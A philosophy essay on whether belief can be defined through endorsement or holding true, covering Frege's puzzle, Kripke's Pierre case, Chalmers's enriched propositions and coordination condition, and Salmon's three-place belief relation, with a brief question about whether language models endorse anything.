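# Can Belief Be Defined Through Endorsement? Belief Reports, Holding True, and the Beliefs of AI Systems

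## Beliefs, belief reports and the several meanings of endorsement

A belief report is a sentence that states what someone believes, such as "Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly". Philosophers of language have argued for more than a century about what makes such sentences true, and philosophers of mind have argued for longer about what a belief is. Cases like Lois's matter to both debates. In the comic-book story, she has watched Superman fly but does not know that he is the same man as Clark Kent, a reporter in her office. When asked, she says that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent cannot.

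Other people's reports of Lois's beliefs raise a puzzle. "Lois believes that Superman can fly" sounds true and "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" sounds false, yet the two sentences differ only in which name they use for the same man. The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the puzzle in 1892, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* discusses this case with "is strong" in place of "can fly". Frege answered that a name inside a belief report refers to a way of picking out its bearer instead of to the bearer himself, so the two reports concern different things and only the first is true. Philosophers in the tradition of Bertrand Russell hold instead that a name contributes only its bearer, inside a report as outside it, which makes the second report true however odd it sounds.

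The two camps agree about Lois herself. Both accept that she would answer yes to one question and no to the other, and that she would be astonished to see Clark Kent fly past the office window. They disagree about someone else's report of what she believes. We therefore need to distinguish the reported belief relation, which is the relation to a proposition that a true report ascribes to Lois, from the state of her mind that makes the report true.

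In ordinary speech, beliefs and belief reports often don't correspond one to one. One state of mind can support reports in several different wordings, and one report can cover many different states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman, Jane, who points at Clark Kent and says that Lois believes that *he* is strong. Jane may well be right, although her hearers learn nothing from "he" about how Lois thinks of the man. Similarly, "Many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics" can be true even if each of those people thinks of Smith in a different way.

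Something must still connect them, and an obvious candidate is what a person is willing to agree to. In 1979, Saul Kripke gave the name "disquotation" to the principle that anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. A converse principle holds that anyone who refuses to accept a sentence does not believe what it expresses. Together, these principles imply the intuitive judgments about Lois, including that she does not believe that Clark Kent can fly. That last judgment contradicts the Russellian view. Kripke suspected that the practice of reporting beliefs breaks down in such cases, and did not conclude that the Russellian view of names was wrong.

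### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. Propositions can be true or false, and people can believe, doubt or suppose them. Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes one view, on which a proposition is the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which it is true. All mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on this view they are the same proposition, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that the cosine of 0 is 1. Robert Stalnaker, who defends the view, replies that mathematical beliefs are about sentences, but few philosophers have accepted this. The view has a similar problem with Lois, who believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, because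 the two claims are true in exactly the same worlds. The main rival view gives propositions a structure like that of a sentence, and its defenders must decide whether that structure contains the man himself or a way of thinking of him.

A propositional attitude is a state of mind in which someone takes a stance towards a proposition. Believing, desiring, hoping and doubting are all examples. The standard belief report has the form "S believes that p", where S stands for a person and p for a sentence, but English also allows reports without a that-clause, such as "Jack believes what Jill said".

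At any given moment, most beliefs in this sense are not in use. Lois believes that Superman can fly even while she is asleep, which makes hers a standing belief. When she looks up, sees the cape and thinks "he's flying", she makes an occurrent judgement, which is a mental event that happens at a particular moment. Kriegel (2013), in *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude*, notes that grammar tracks this distinction, since we can say that someone is *judging* that p but not that she is *believing* that p. A judgement usually leaves a standing belief behind, but not always. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes people who sincerely avow that the races are intellectually equal yet often act and react as if they were not. He thinks these people judge that the races are equal without fully having the standing belief, and he regards their state as in between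 believing and not believing. People also have tacit beliefs, which they probably don't store separately. For example, most adults believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven and so on without end. A definition of belief has to cover tacit beliefs too, or give a reason for leaving them out.

### Holding true, and what it is not

People can have different attitudes to the same proposition, such as that a certain old bridge will bear a forty-tonne lorry. The engineer who signs the permit after finishing her calculations holds it true. A student who reads it in a textbook exercise, and understands it without forming any view about the bridge, entertains it. The engineer's colleague, who distrusts her figures, may suppose it for the sake of argument, to show that it implies an impossible load on the piers. A haulier whose depot is on the far bank desires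 it to be true, however likely he thinks it is.

On Kriegel's account, the difference between the engineer and the student would be that the engineer affirms the proposition. Kriegel describes entertaining as neutral: to entertain a proposition is to take no position on whether it is true or whether its truth would be good. He tentatively suggests that judging is entertaining plus affirming, and that supposing is entertaining plus a kind of mock affirmation. This is attractive because it finds a common core in all these attitudes, but Kriegel treats affirming as a primitive, so his analysis doesn't explain what affirming is.

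Some deny that anyone ever merely entertains a proposition. Eric Mandelbaum has argued that people believe whatever comes to mind as soon as they think of it, and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this the Spinozan theory of belief acquisition and contrasts it with a Cartesian theory, on which people can grasp a proposition before they accept it, reject it or suspend judgement. Kriegel answers from introspection that someone can have a difficult sentence of Spinoza's in mind and notice that they have never taken a stance on it. Mandelbaum replies that beliefs are dispositions, which introspection does not reveal. But Kriegel points out that if entertaining a proposition only *causes* a belief in it, entertaining and believing are still distinct. That seems right, and the Spinozan theory needs the distinction anyway, because a person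 who has rejected a proposition still understands it but no longer believes it.

The phrase "holding true" still needs a more precise meaning. Shah and Velleman (2005) observe in *Doxastic Deliberation* that believing, assuming and imagining all involve regarding a proposition as true in some sense. The sceptical colleague regards the proposition about the bridge as true in this way for a few lines of her argument. Shah and Velleman call this wide family "acceptance". (Below, the word has the meaning other philosophers give it, a policy of treating a proposition as true for some purpose, as a scientist may do with a theory she does not think literally correct.) On their account, belief differs from the rest of the family because it responds to evidence in ways that tend towards truth, and because it is correct if and only if the proposition is true. An assumption that has served its purpose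 in an argument is no worse for being false. From here on, "holding true" means only the committed attitude, which the engineer has and her colleague lacks, and leaves open what the commitment amounts to.

### Direction of fit

Many philosophers have hoped to explain the difference between belief and desire with a metaphor. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the list has tea on it and the man buys coffee, the mistake lies in his shopping. If he buys tea and the detective writes "coffee", the mistake lies in the record. Beliefs, like the detective's record, are supposed to match the world, so philosophers say they have a mind-to-world direction of fit. Desires are like the shopping list. A mismatch with the world doesn't make a desire faulty, and the person who has it will try to change the world,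 so desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit.

This separates the engineer from the haulier well enough, but it does not single out belief, because perceptual experiences can also meet Anscombe's test without being beliefs. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what looks like a puddle ahead. Her visual experience belongs with the detective's record, because if the road looks wet but is dry, the error is in her experience and not in the road. Yet she does not believe that the road is wet.

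Suppositions are a harder case, because the verdict depends on how one interprets the metaphor of direction of fit. On the usual reading, a state has belief's direction if it ought to be given up when the facts are against it. Suppositions then do not qualify, since the colleague may go on supposing that the bridge will hold while certain that it will not. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, thinks this result shows a fault in the usual reading, which in his view conflates an attitude's direction with its aim. He looks at inference instead. If one believes that the office door is shut, and that if it is shut Professor Smith is away, one can validly infer that Smith is away. The inference is just as valid if one only assumes that the door is shut, but it fails if one only wants the door shut or orders someone to shut it. By that test, assuming and even fantasising have belief's direction.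 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* notes that no account of direction of fit is generally accepted, so the point about suppositions persuades only those who share the account behind it. A philosopher can exclude suppositions by choosing the stricter reading, but then the requirement that belief answer to truth is what excludes them, and the metaphor adds little.

Michael Smith proposed a more exact, causal version of the direction-of-fit account in 1994. A belief that p tends to disappear when its owner has a perception with the content that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to survive such a perception and to move its owner to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that if "perception" includes believing what one sees, Smith has used belief to explain belief. If it means a mere appearance, the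 driver who sees an apparent puddle is a counterexample, because the appearance has no tendency to shake her belief that the road is dry. They add two cases that Smith's test would misclassify: a man who remains sure that 2 + 2 = 4 whatever appears to him, and a football fan whose desire for her team to win disappears as soon as it starts to lose. Frost (2012) goes further and calls direction of fit "a hopeless idea".

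The metaphor is still useful for telling belief-like states from desire-like ones, and it is common throughout this literature. But it fails as a definition of holding true. Sobel and Copp's dilemma matters here because anyone who wants to define belief through another state has to describe that state without appealing to belief again.

### What "endorsement" means

The word "endorsement" has several uses here. The most important is holding a proposition true, as the engineer does with the proposition about the bridge. David Chalmers uses the word this way when he treats belief as a reported relation that rests on a deeper state of endorsing.

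Other writers use "endorsement" for a person's reflective approval of her own attitudes. A man who tenses up when a stranger of another race sits beside him, and is ashamed of it, does not endorse his reaction in this sense. Psychologists who study implicit bias similarly contrast such reactions with the attitudes a person consciously endorses. A person can also believe something without approving of the belief. A jealous husband may be unable to stop believing that his wife has lied to him, and think badly of himself for believing it. Finally, the philosopher Will Fleisher uses "endorsement" for a researcher's commitment to a theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists with acceptance among the belief-like attitudes. From here on, "endorsement" means holding true unless it is labeled as one of the other two senses.

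An obvious worry about defining belief as endorsement, in the sense of holding true, is that the two words may just be synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces belief as, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case or regarding it as true. Lois's case suggests how the definition could still be informative. Whether she counts as believing that Clark Kent can fly may depend partly on the words other people use to describe her, whereas what she holds true is a fact about Lois alone.

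So three questions need answers. What do belief reports describe, if not simply the believer's state? Can belief be defined through endorsement, or does every account of endorsement rely on belief? Do artificial systems endorse anything?

Philosophers could once treat the question of whether machines have beliefs as a curiosity, because thermostats and chess programs counted as believers only on very permissive theories or in a borrowed sense of the word. Language models have made that harder to do. A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers set the network's internal numbers, often many billions, by training it to predict enormous quantities of human writing, and then usually train it further to give helpful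 answers. The human writing includes astronomy textbooks and the forums of people who think the Earth is flat. To predict both well, the network needs a good deal of information about what astronomers and flat-earthers would say, but it can have that information without holding either group's claims true.

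## Belief as a reported relation built on endorsement

Joan has taken up stargazing. She can find Hesperus, the bright light low in the west after sunset, and Phosphorus, the bright light in the east before dawn, but she doesn't know that both are the planet Venus. If a friend says "Joan believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus", the friend is wrong. Joan later reads in an astronomy book that the two are one planet, and the same sentence becomes true.

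In *Propositions and Attitude Ascriptions*, Chalmers (2011) starts from this report about Joan and asks what propositions are and what we do when we ascribe attitudes to them. His answer distinguishes a fact about Joan, that she endorses various contents, from her friend's report about her. The report's that-clause expresses a content of its own, and the report is true if Joan endorses something that matches that content closely enough. Most of the account concerns what these contents are and what counts as a match.

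### Two kinds of content

Chalmers keeps the Russellian view of names as part of his account. The Russellian content of "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is ⟨⟨Venus, Venus⟩, =⟩, which consists of Venus, Venus again and the relation of identity. "Hesperus is Hesperus" has the same Russellian content.

A well-known thought experiment shows why an account of belief needs this level. Oscar lives on Earth, and his twin lives on Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that a superficially identical liquid, XYZ, takes the place of H2O. Oscar believes that water is wet. His twin doesn't, because his thoughts are about XYZ, even though the two men are alike on the inside. So part of what makes a report of Oscar's belief true lies outside his head. Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, uses this case as the first of six puzzles about thought.

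But Russellian content can't explain why Joan learned anything from the astronomy book. To explain that, Chalmers adds a primary intension, which he called an "epistemic intension" in the 2002 paper. An intension is a function that takes a possibility and returns what an expression refers to there, or whether a thought is true there. For primary intensions, the possibilities are "scenarios", which are fully detailed hypotheses about how the world might actually be that reasoning alone cannot rule out. Each scenario marks a person and a time as its centre, because a complete description of a universe would not tell you where in it you are. Suppose a universe contains one planet with H2O in its oceans and another with XYZ. Someone who knows all this still can't tell whether water is H2O until she knows which planet is hers.

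To find out whether a thought is true at a scenario, we treat the scenario as a hypothesis about our own surroundings and work out what follows. Chalmers also gives a more exact test. Let D be a complete description of the scenario, and S a sentence that expresses the thought. The scenario verifies the thought if the conditional "if D, then S" is a priori, meaning that reasoning can justify it conclusively without experience. D may contain "I" and "now", which locate the centre, but not most names or words such as "water", because we are trying to work out what they refer to.

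In Joan's case, the primary intension of "Hesperus" picks out, very roughly, the bright object at a certain point in the evening sky around whoever is at the centre, and that of "Phosphorus" does the same for the morning sky. The thought that Hesperus is Phosphorus is true in the scenario Joan actually inhabits, where one planet occupies both places, but false in scenarios where two different bodies occupy them. The thought that Hesperus is Hesperus is true in every scenario that contains such an evening light. The two thoughts therefore have different primary intensions, and the difference corresponds to what Joan needed the book to find out.

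Gioulatou (2016), in *Hyperintensionality*, objects that Chalmers gets this difference only by appealing to impossible worlds, since there is no possible world in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus. That seems wrong, at least for the 2002 version. A world with one bright body in the evening sky and another in the morning sky is possible on either of two ways of thinking about it. If we think of it as a way things could have gone, both names still refer to Venus, and at least one of the two bodies isn't Venus. If we think of it as a hypothesis about our own world, it implies that Hesperus and Phosphorus are two things.

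She argues more convincingly that the primary intensions solve the puzzle about names, and that the structure of Chalmers's propositions contributes nothing to the solution. The structure does distinguish 2 + 2 = 4 from 3 + 3 = 6, which have different parts, so Chalmers avoids the possible-worlds view's difficulty with mathematical beliefs.

Chalmers joins the two kinds of content part by part. In Gioulatou's exposition, each simple expression gets a pair made up of its primary intension and the thing it actually refers to. Let H and P be the primary intensions of the two names, V the planet Venus, and I the primary intension of "is". "Hesperus is Phosphorus" then expresses this enriched proposition:

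⟨⟨(H, V), (P, V)⟩, (I, =)⟩

"Hesperus is Hesperus" expresses ⟨⟨(H, V), (H, V)⟩, (I, =)⟩. It has the same Russellian content as "Hesperus is Phosphorus", which we get by deleting the first member of every pair, but a different structured primary intension, which we get by deleting the second. Chalmers calls an enriched proposition necessary if it is true at all possible worlds and a priori if it is true at all scenarios. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is necessary but not a priori, as Kripke famously argued, because Venus could not have failed to be Venus, but people had to look at the sky to learn that the two lights were the same object.

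### Coordination and the truth condition

The simplest definition using enriched propositions, that Joan believes that p if and only if she endorses p, is too strict. Joan might think of Hesperus as the light that her star chart labels in red, while her friend thinks of it as the light that appears over the barn. They would then attach slightly different primary intensions to the name, and under this definition the friend could never use it to say truly what Joan believes about the planet. Gioulatou mentions Kripke's Pierre, who heard of London in French as "Londres". A speaker can truly say that Pierre believes London is pretty, although Pierre would not endorse the exact proposition that the speaker's "London is pretty" expresses.

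Chalmers therefore requires only a match, which he calls coordination. Brogaard (2006), in *Bach and Chalmers on Belief Reports*, summarised the condition five years before the account appeared in print. In symbols:

B(A, p) if and only if there is some q such that E(A, q) and C(q, p)

A is the person whom the report describes, and p is the enriched proposition that the that-clause expresses in the speaker's mouth. B is the reported belief relation, which the verb "believes" stands for. E(A, q) means that A endorses the enriched proposition q, and C(q, p) means that q is coordinate with p. If S is the sentence that follows "that", we can define coordination as follows:

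C(q, p) if and only if q has the same Russellian content as p, and q has a primary intension appropriate to S as the speaker uses it

Before Joan opens the astronomy book, she endorses the contents that Hesperus is Hesperus and that Phosphorus is Phosphorus. Both have the right Russellian content, ⟨⟨Venus, Venus⟩, =⟩, but neither has an appropriate primary intension. To suit the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus", a content would have to pick out one thing as the evening light and one as the morning light. Nothing Joan endorses has both the right Russellian content and an appropriate primary intension, so the friend's report is false.

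Joan may even endorse the content that Hesperus is *not* Phosphorus. At the Russellian level, she then holds that Venus is not Venus, which cannot be true. Yet she isn't irrational, because the primary intension of her thought is true at many scenarios, and she could not have worked out by reasoning alone that she doesn't live in one of them.

After reading the book, she endorses ⟨⟨(H\*, V), (P\*, V)⟩, (I, =)⟩, where H\* and P\* are her own ways of picking out the planet. Her friend's words express a slightly different proposition, but the one she endorses meets both conditions, so the report is now true.

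Gioulatou notes that Chalmers leaves open how different H\* may be from H. On her reading, the ancients could believe that Hesperus is the evening star by thinking of it under any of several descriptions, such as the thing that appears at a given spot in the night sky, but not under a description that belongs with "Phosphorus". Many descriptions fall between these two kinds. Some vagueness is reasonable, since our judgements about belief reports are vague too, but it makes the account hard to refute. If a report sounds true but the formula makes it false, a defender can always reply that the standard for an appropriate intension is looser in that context.

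### "I am in danger"

Maria stands in a warehouse aisle, looking up at a security monitor. On it she sees a woman from behind, with a forklift reversing towards her. Maria thinks "that woman is in danger" and looks for an alarm button. Then she recognises her own coat and jumps out of the way.

Chalmers discusses this sort of belief in the 2002 paper. Someone who believes that she herself is in danger will take evasive action, but she might do something else if she believes only that a certain person is in danger and doesn't realise that she is that person. Maria's two thoughts have the same Russellian content, which consists of Maria and the property of being in danger, so Russellian content can't explain why she jumps only after the second.

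The primary intension of "I" picks out whoever is at the centre of the scenario. Call it c. The primary intension of Maria's "that woman" picks out, roughly, whoever appears on the screen in front of the person at the centre. Call it w. If d is the primary intension of "in danger", Maria first endorses

⟨(w, Maria), (d, being in danger)⟩

and then, once she has recognised the coat, she also endorses

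⟨(c, Maria), (d, being in danger)⟩

The two contents differ in any scenario where the person at the centre is safe and is watching somebody else on the screen. Maria ruled out such scenarios only when she saw the coat.

Suppose a colleague on the walkway says "Maria believes that she is in danger" while Maria is still looking for the alarm. The Russellian condition is already met, so whether his report is true depends on whether w is appropriate to the word "she". Most listeners would say the report isn't true, because they would take it to mean that Maria is worried about herself. The formula gives the same result if only c is appropriate to "she".

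The same scene shows why an appropriate primary intension can differ from that of the speaker's sentence. Suppose the forklift turns towards the walkway and the colleague says "Maria believes that *I* am in danger". His word "I" has c as its primary intension and refers to him. Maria thinks of him as that man up there. She cannot endorse a content that pairs c with him, because in her thoughts c always picks out Maria. If coordination required identical primary intensions, speakers could never use "I" to report what others believe about them.

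Some philosophers draw a more radical conclusion from first-person beliefs. *Belief Reports and the Property Theory of Content* considers Valerie, who believes that she herself is a spy. On the property theory, which goes back to David Lewis, the content of her belief is the property of being a spy, not a proposition. She "self-ascribes" this property, meaning she takes herself to have it.

The property theory is closer to Chalmers's view than it sounds. A set of centred scenarios sorts possible individuals into two groups, much as a property does, so the primary intension of Maria's "I am in danger" plays nearly the same role as the property of being in danger. Chalmers also includes Maria herself in the content, which gives it an ordinary truth-value and means that only she can endorse it. The choice between the two views still affects what endorsement is. If the property theory is right,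 then at least in first-person cases, a person who endorses something takes herself to be a certain way, and "holding a proposition true" is not quite the right description.

The example of "I" is better supported than the example of names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* describes David Kaplan's two-dimensional treatment of "I", "that" and "here" as widely used. It contrasts this treatment with a more ambitious claim by Lewis, Frank Jackson and Chalmers that a generalised version can isolate an a priori part of meaning. A philosopher who rejects the ambitious claim will reject H and P and need another explanation of Joan's ignorance.

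Gioulatou also describes the theory of Mark Crimmins and John Perry, who explain such cases by "notions", a thinker's own particular ideas of an object. On their theory, Joan would have two notions of Venus and no belief linking them as notions of one thing. One could still keep the two levels by substituting notions for primary intensions. A report would then be true because of a matching state in the believer.

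### What follows for belief reports

A single endorsed content can make many reports true. Once Joan knows her astronomy, she might endorse the content that Hesperus is hot. Her friend can then truly say that Joan believes that Hesperus is hot, or point at the planet and say that Joan believes that *that* is hot. If nobody in the conversation cares about the names, "Joan believes that Phosphorus is hot" can also count as true. Joan doesn't need three beliefs for these three reports to be true. Jane's report that Lois believes that *he* is strong works in the same way. The word "he" implies little about how Lois thinks of the man, so the content she would express with "Superman is strong" is enough to make the report true. That content usually wouldn't be enough if Jane used the name "Clark Kent" instead.

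Conversely, two people can believe the same thing by endorsing different contents. Joan and her friend both believe that Hesperus is bright, one by way of a star chart and the other by way of a barn. By contrast, Oscar and his twin have thoughts with the same primary intensions about the liquid in their taps, and they will behave alike when thirsty, but no report that uses the word "water" is true of both. Two strangers who each think "I am in danger" will likewise both jump, though one believes something about herself and the other something about himself. Anyone predicting what a person will do should therefore look at the primary intension of what she endorses, and may be misled by the words of a true report.

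Context can change whether a belief report is true without changing what anyone endorses. On Brogaard's account, the speaker's context settles which endorsed content is relevant. Suppose two people who know that Clark Kent is Superman are wondering whether Lois has seen him fly, and one says, "Of course Lois believes Clark can fly, she watched him do it on Tuesday". In that conversation the remark may well be true. In the newspaper office it would be false, although Lois is in the same state. So if belief is the reported relation, the question whether Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly has no answer until we fix a context, even though we need no such context to ask whether she endorses a particular enriched proposition.

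Brogaard sees it as an advantage of the account that "believes" still stands for a relation between two things, a person and a proposition. The theories she contrasts it with add a third, a mode of presentation that the sentence doesn't mention. She also concludes that Chalmers must reject, as Kent Bach does, the assumption that a true report has to specify a proposition the person believes. Whether he must depends on what "believes" means in that assumption. By the formula, Joan stands in the relation B to the proposition that her friend's words express, so she believes it in the reported sense, even if she doesn't endorse it.

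Endorsed contents are probably more than a device for getting the truth-values of English sentences right. The best evidence for this comes from cases where nobody reports a belief but people still have credences, which are numerical degrees of confidence in propositions. Before she read the book, Joan might have been certain that Hesperus is Hesperus while giving odds of twenty to one against its being Phosphorus. If her credences attached to Russellian contents, she would be both certain and extremely doubtful of the same thing. Chalmers (2011), in *Frege's puzzle and the objects of credence*, uses cases like this to argue that the objects and properties a credence concerns do not determine what it attaches to. He proposes that credences attach to sets of epistemically possible scenarios instead. A theory of how Joan ought to bet needs these finer contents whatever we decide about the verb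 "believes". However, the argument supports only part of the enriched proposition, because Venus itself does not appear in the objects of credence that Chalmers proposes.

The semantics also has technical difficulties, particularly with sentences that put a claim about belief inside a claim about possibility, such as "Joan might have believed that Hesperus is Phosphorus". Chalmers and Rabern recount in *Two-dimensional semantics and the nesting problem* that Scott Soames called such nested constructions the "chief technical problem" for strong forms of two-dimensionalism. Failure to handle these sentences would weaken the account of what complex reports mean, but not the idea that Joan endorses things.

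### Does the account say what endorsement is?

The formula defines B, the reported relation, in terms of E. Whether it also explains what belief is depends on whether we can explain E without appealing to belief.

Chalmers does not appear to define belief through endorsement. The truth condition that Gioulatou quotes from his paper doesn't use the word "endorses"; a report is true of someone who "has a belief with the Russellian content of S" and an appropriate structured primary intension. Gioulatou glosses endorsement as, roughly, having a belief with the same structured content. Substituting this gloss into the formula gives "Joan believes that p if and only if she has a belief whose content is coordinate with p."

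This definition isn't quite circular, because its two sides concern different things. "Believes that p" on the left refers to the relation that a report ascribes to Joan, which varies with the speaker's context, while "has a belief" on the right refers to a state of Joan's that does not. A weather service might stipulate that "freezing" applies to any temperature at or below 0°C. This definition would work well for its forecasts, but it would not explain what temperature is. In the same way, Chalmers gives an informative definition of the reported relation but does not explain what it is to have a belief.

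Gioulatou adds that Chalmers speaks of beliefs as structured representations in the mind only to simplify matters. He thinks we can do without these representations, provided that people can stand in psychological relations to the appropriate structured contents. A creature with nothing like sentences in its head might therefore still endorse something. But supposing and desiring are also psychological relations to contents, so we still need to know which relation endorsing is.

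Without an account of E, the truth condition doesn't distinguish belief from supposition or hope, because the enriched propositions and the coordination condition serve reports of all three equally well. Before Joan read the book, she might have supposed, for the sake of argument, that Hesperus is Phosphorus, to work out where the light should appear next week. We can get a truth condition for "Joan supposes that Hesperus is Phosphorus" by keeping A, p, q and C and replacing E with a relation of supposing. Replacing E with a relation of hoping gives a truth condition for "Joan hopes that Hesperus is Phosphorus".

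Chalmers makes a similar distinction in later work. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his paper on understanding AI systems through their propositional attitudes, lists belief, desire, credence, intention and supposition among those attitudes. He argues that such an understanding requires attitudes and not just propositions. But he describes belief only by saying that someone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 stands in that attitude to the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4.

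The theory of primary intensions uses a notion of acceptance that sounds much like holding true. In the 2002 paper, Chalmers explains verification by saying that if I accept that a scenario obtains, I should accept the thought it verifies. This rule describes what someone who accepts one thing is rationally committed to accepting next, but it doesn't define acceptance.

In the 2002 paper, Chalmers also uses "endorses" in a way that could mislead. He writes that a thought "endorses" the scenarios that verify it. A thought can stand in this relation to a scenario whether or not anyone holds the thought true. He counts hypotheses as thoughts, so a chemist's hypothesis that water is XYZ "endorses" the XYZ scenarios even if the chemist is certain that the hypothesis is false.

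Chalmers's account of content may in turn depend on the idea of holding true. It uses the a priori, which he defines in terms of what reasoning could justify, and to justify a thought is presumably to justify holding it true. He could reply that whether "if D, then S" is a priori doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. That reply works if we can describe good reasoning without mentioning what the reasoner accepts at each step.

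The account doesn't explain E, but it restricts what E can be. Belief reports cover standing beliefs, so endorsing cannot be an occurrent judgement unless we amend the formula to include a disposition to judge. Tacit beliefs impose a stricter requirement. The claims that there are fewer than nine planets and fewer than ten have different Russellian contents, because one contains nine and the other contains ten. Coordination requires the same Russellian content, so endorsing the first claim can't make a report of belief in the second true. Joan must endorse each claim of this kind separately, however large the number.

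If endorsing a content meant having a separate record of it in the brain, Joan would need infinitely many records. Defenders of a theory based on stored records must therefore also count some obvious consequences of those records as endorsed, and specify how obvious a consequence must be. A theory based on dispositions doesn't require infinitely many records, but its defenders must specify which dispositions matter without describing them as the dispositions of a believer.

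## Rival accounts that link belief reports to assent

On Chalmers's account, a belief report about Joan is true because of some further content that she endorses. Kripke's disquotation principle is simpler because it lets us infer what people believe directly from the sentences they agree to. In the version he gave in "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979), if a normal English speaker reflects on "p" and sincerely assents to it, then he believes that p.

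Any unambiguous everyday English sentence can replace "p", as long as it contains no word like "I" or "she", whose reference depends on the occasion. A "normal" speaker uses the words to mean what other speakers mean by them. "On reflection" rules out slips and misreadings, and "sincerely" rules out lying, acting and irony. Understood this way, the principle seemed self-evident to Kripke, but he then described a man for whom it seems to give an impossible result.

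### Pierre and London

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He reads brochures about a city he calls "Londres" and comes to assent to "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to London and picks up English from the people around him, without a dictionary or a class. He sees only ugly parts of the city and doesn't realise it is the one in the brochures. He comes to assent to "London is not pretty", and he still assents to the French sentence.

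To get a contradiction out of this, Kripke needs one more principle, which is that a literal translation of a true sentence is also true. Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, sets out every assumption separately. In a slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

1. Pierre is a normal French speaker and, on reflection, sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie". (From the story.)
2. "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true in French. (From 1, by the French version of disquotation.)
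3. Pierre believes that London is pretty. (From 2, by translation.)
4. Pierre is a normal English speaker and, on reflection, sincerely assents to "London is not pretty". (From the story.)
5. Pierre believes that London is not pretty. (From 4, by disquotation.)
6. Pierre believes a proposition and its negation. (From 3 and 5.)
7. Pierre is rational, and a rational person in his position does not believe a proposition and its negation.

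The last two lines conflict. Kripke would not give up the last line, because Pierre could be a leading logician and still have no way to discover his mistake by reasoning alone. In Kripke's words, Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen".

A stronger version of the puzzle leaves out rationality and uses a strengthened principle, on which a normal speaker who isn't hiding his opinions will be disposed to assent to "p" if *and only if* he believes that p. Pierre hides nothing and has no tendency to assent to "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty. But according to line 3, he does. The contradiction is now ours, not Pierre's, because we have both asserted and denied that he believes London is pretty.

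Kripke's second example raises the same problem within English, so rejecting the translation principle would not solve it. Peter hears of a pianist named Paderewski and later of a Polish statesman with the same name. They are the same man, but Peter assumes they are two people because he thinks politicians are never musical. He assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" when he has the pianist in mind and to its negation when he has the statesman in mind.

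*Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* defends ascribing neither belief to Pierre, because his assent doesn't justify us in ascribing either one. This seems hard to accept. Before he left France, Pierre had the same opinion as every other reader of the brochures, and we would have reported it without hesitation. He has not changed his mind since, and it is hard to see how learning English could have made him lose that belief.

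A two-level account offers a better way out. In Chalmers's terms, Pierre endorses two contents about one city. The first represents London as pretty and identifies it as the city in the brochures. The second represents it as not pretty and identifies it as the city around him. Both would be true if these were two different cities, the first pretty and the second not, so reasoning alone cannot show Pierre that he has made a mistake. If both contents are close enough to what speakers mean by "London", then both reports are true. The rationality assumption then fails for the beliefs that true reports ascribe to Pierre, but a similar rule still applies to the contents he endorses, and he doesn't break it.

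The strengthened principle fails for a different reason. A report is true if the believer endorses *some* suitable content. Pierre's refusal to assent to "London is pretty" shows that he endorses no such content through the English name, but he may still endorse the one he acquired in France. Graeme Forbes reached a similar conclusion in a 1994 paper, whose abstract The Logic Museum reprints. He argued that the puzzle concerns the difficulty others have in reporting a confused man's beliefs.

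### Salmon's three-place relation

Nathan Salmon answers the puzzle without Fregean contents. He holds the Russellian view of names and accepts that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't. He thinks Pierre's circumstances completely excuse the contradiction.

The theory behind this verdict comes from his book *Frege's Puzzle* (1986). Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, summarises it as an analysis of belief through a relation called BEL, which holds between a person, a proposition and a way of taking the proposition:

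A believes p if and only if A is familiar with p in some way x such that BEL(A, p, x)

BEL(A, p, x) means that A agrees to p, or mentally assents to it, when she takes it in way x. To cover standing beliefs, this assent has to be a disposition that she would exercise if p came to mind in the right way. Salmon says little about what ways of taking a proposition are. He requires only that a fully rational person who has conflicting attitudes to one proposition takes it in different ways. Often the sentence used to present a proposition determines how someone takes it. Lois takes the same proposition differently when it is presented in the words "Clark Kent is Superman" than when it is presented in the words "Superman is Superman".

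On Salmon's view, these two sentences express the same proposition, and agreeing to a proposition under one wording is enough to believe it. Lois agrees to this one under the second wording, so she believes that Clark Kent is Superman. She also believes that Superman is not Superman, because she agrees to "Clark Kent is not Superman". Pierre believes the contradiction that London is pretty and London is not pretty, since he would assent to the half-French sentence "Londres is pretty but London is not".

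Salmon makes these results less strange by distinguishing two things that "doesn't believe" could mean. Someone fails to believe a proposition if there is no way of taking it in which they agree to it. They *withhold* belief, in his sense, if they are familiar with it in at least one way and don't agree to it when taking it in that way. Lois both believes the proposition that Clark Kent is Superman and withholds belief from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens inferring a lack of belief from a single refusal to agree to arguing that Sally can't have walked to school because she didn't go there naked.

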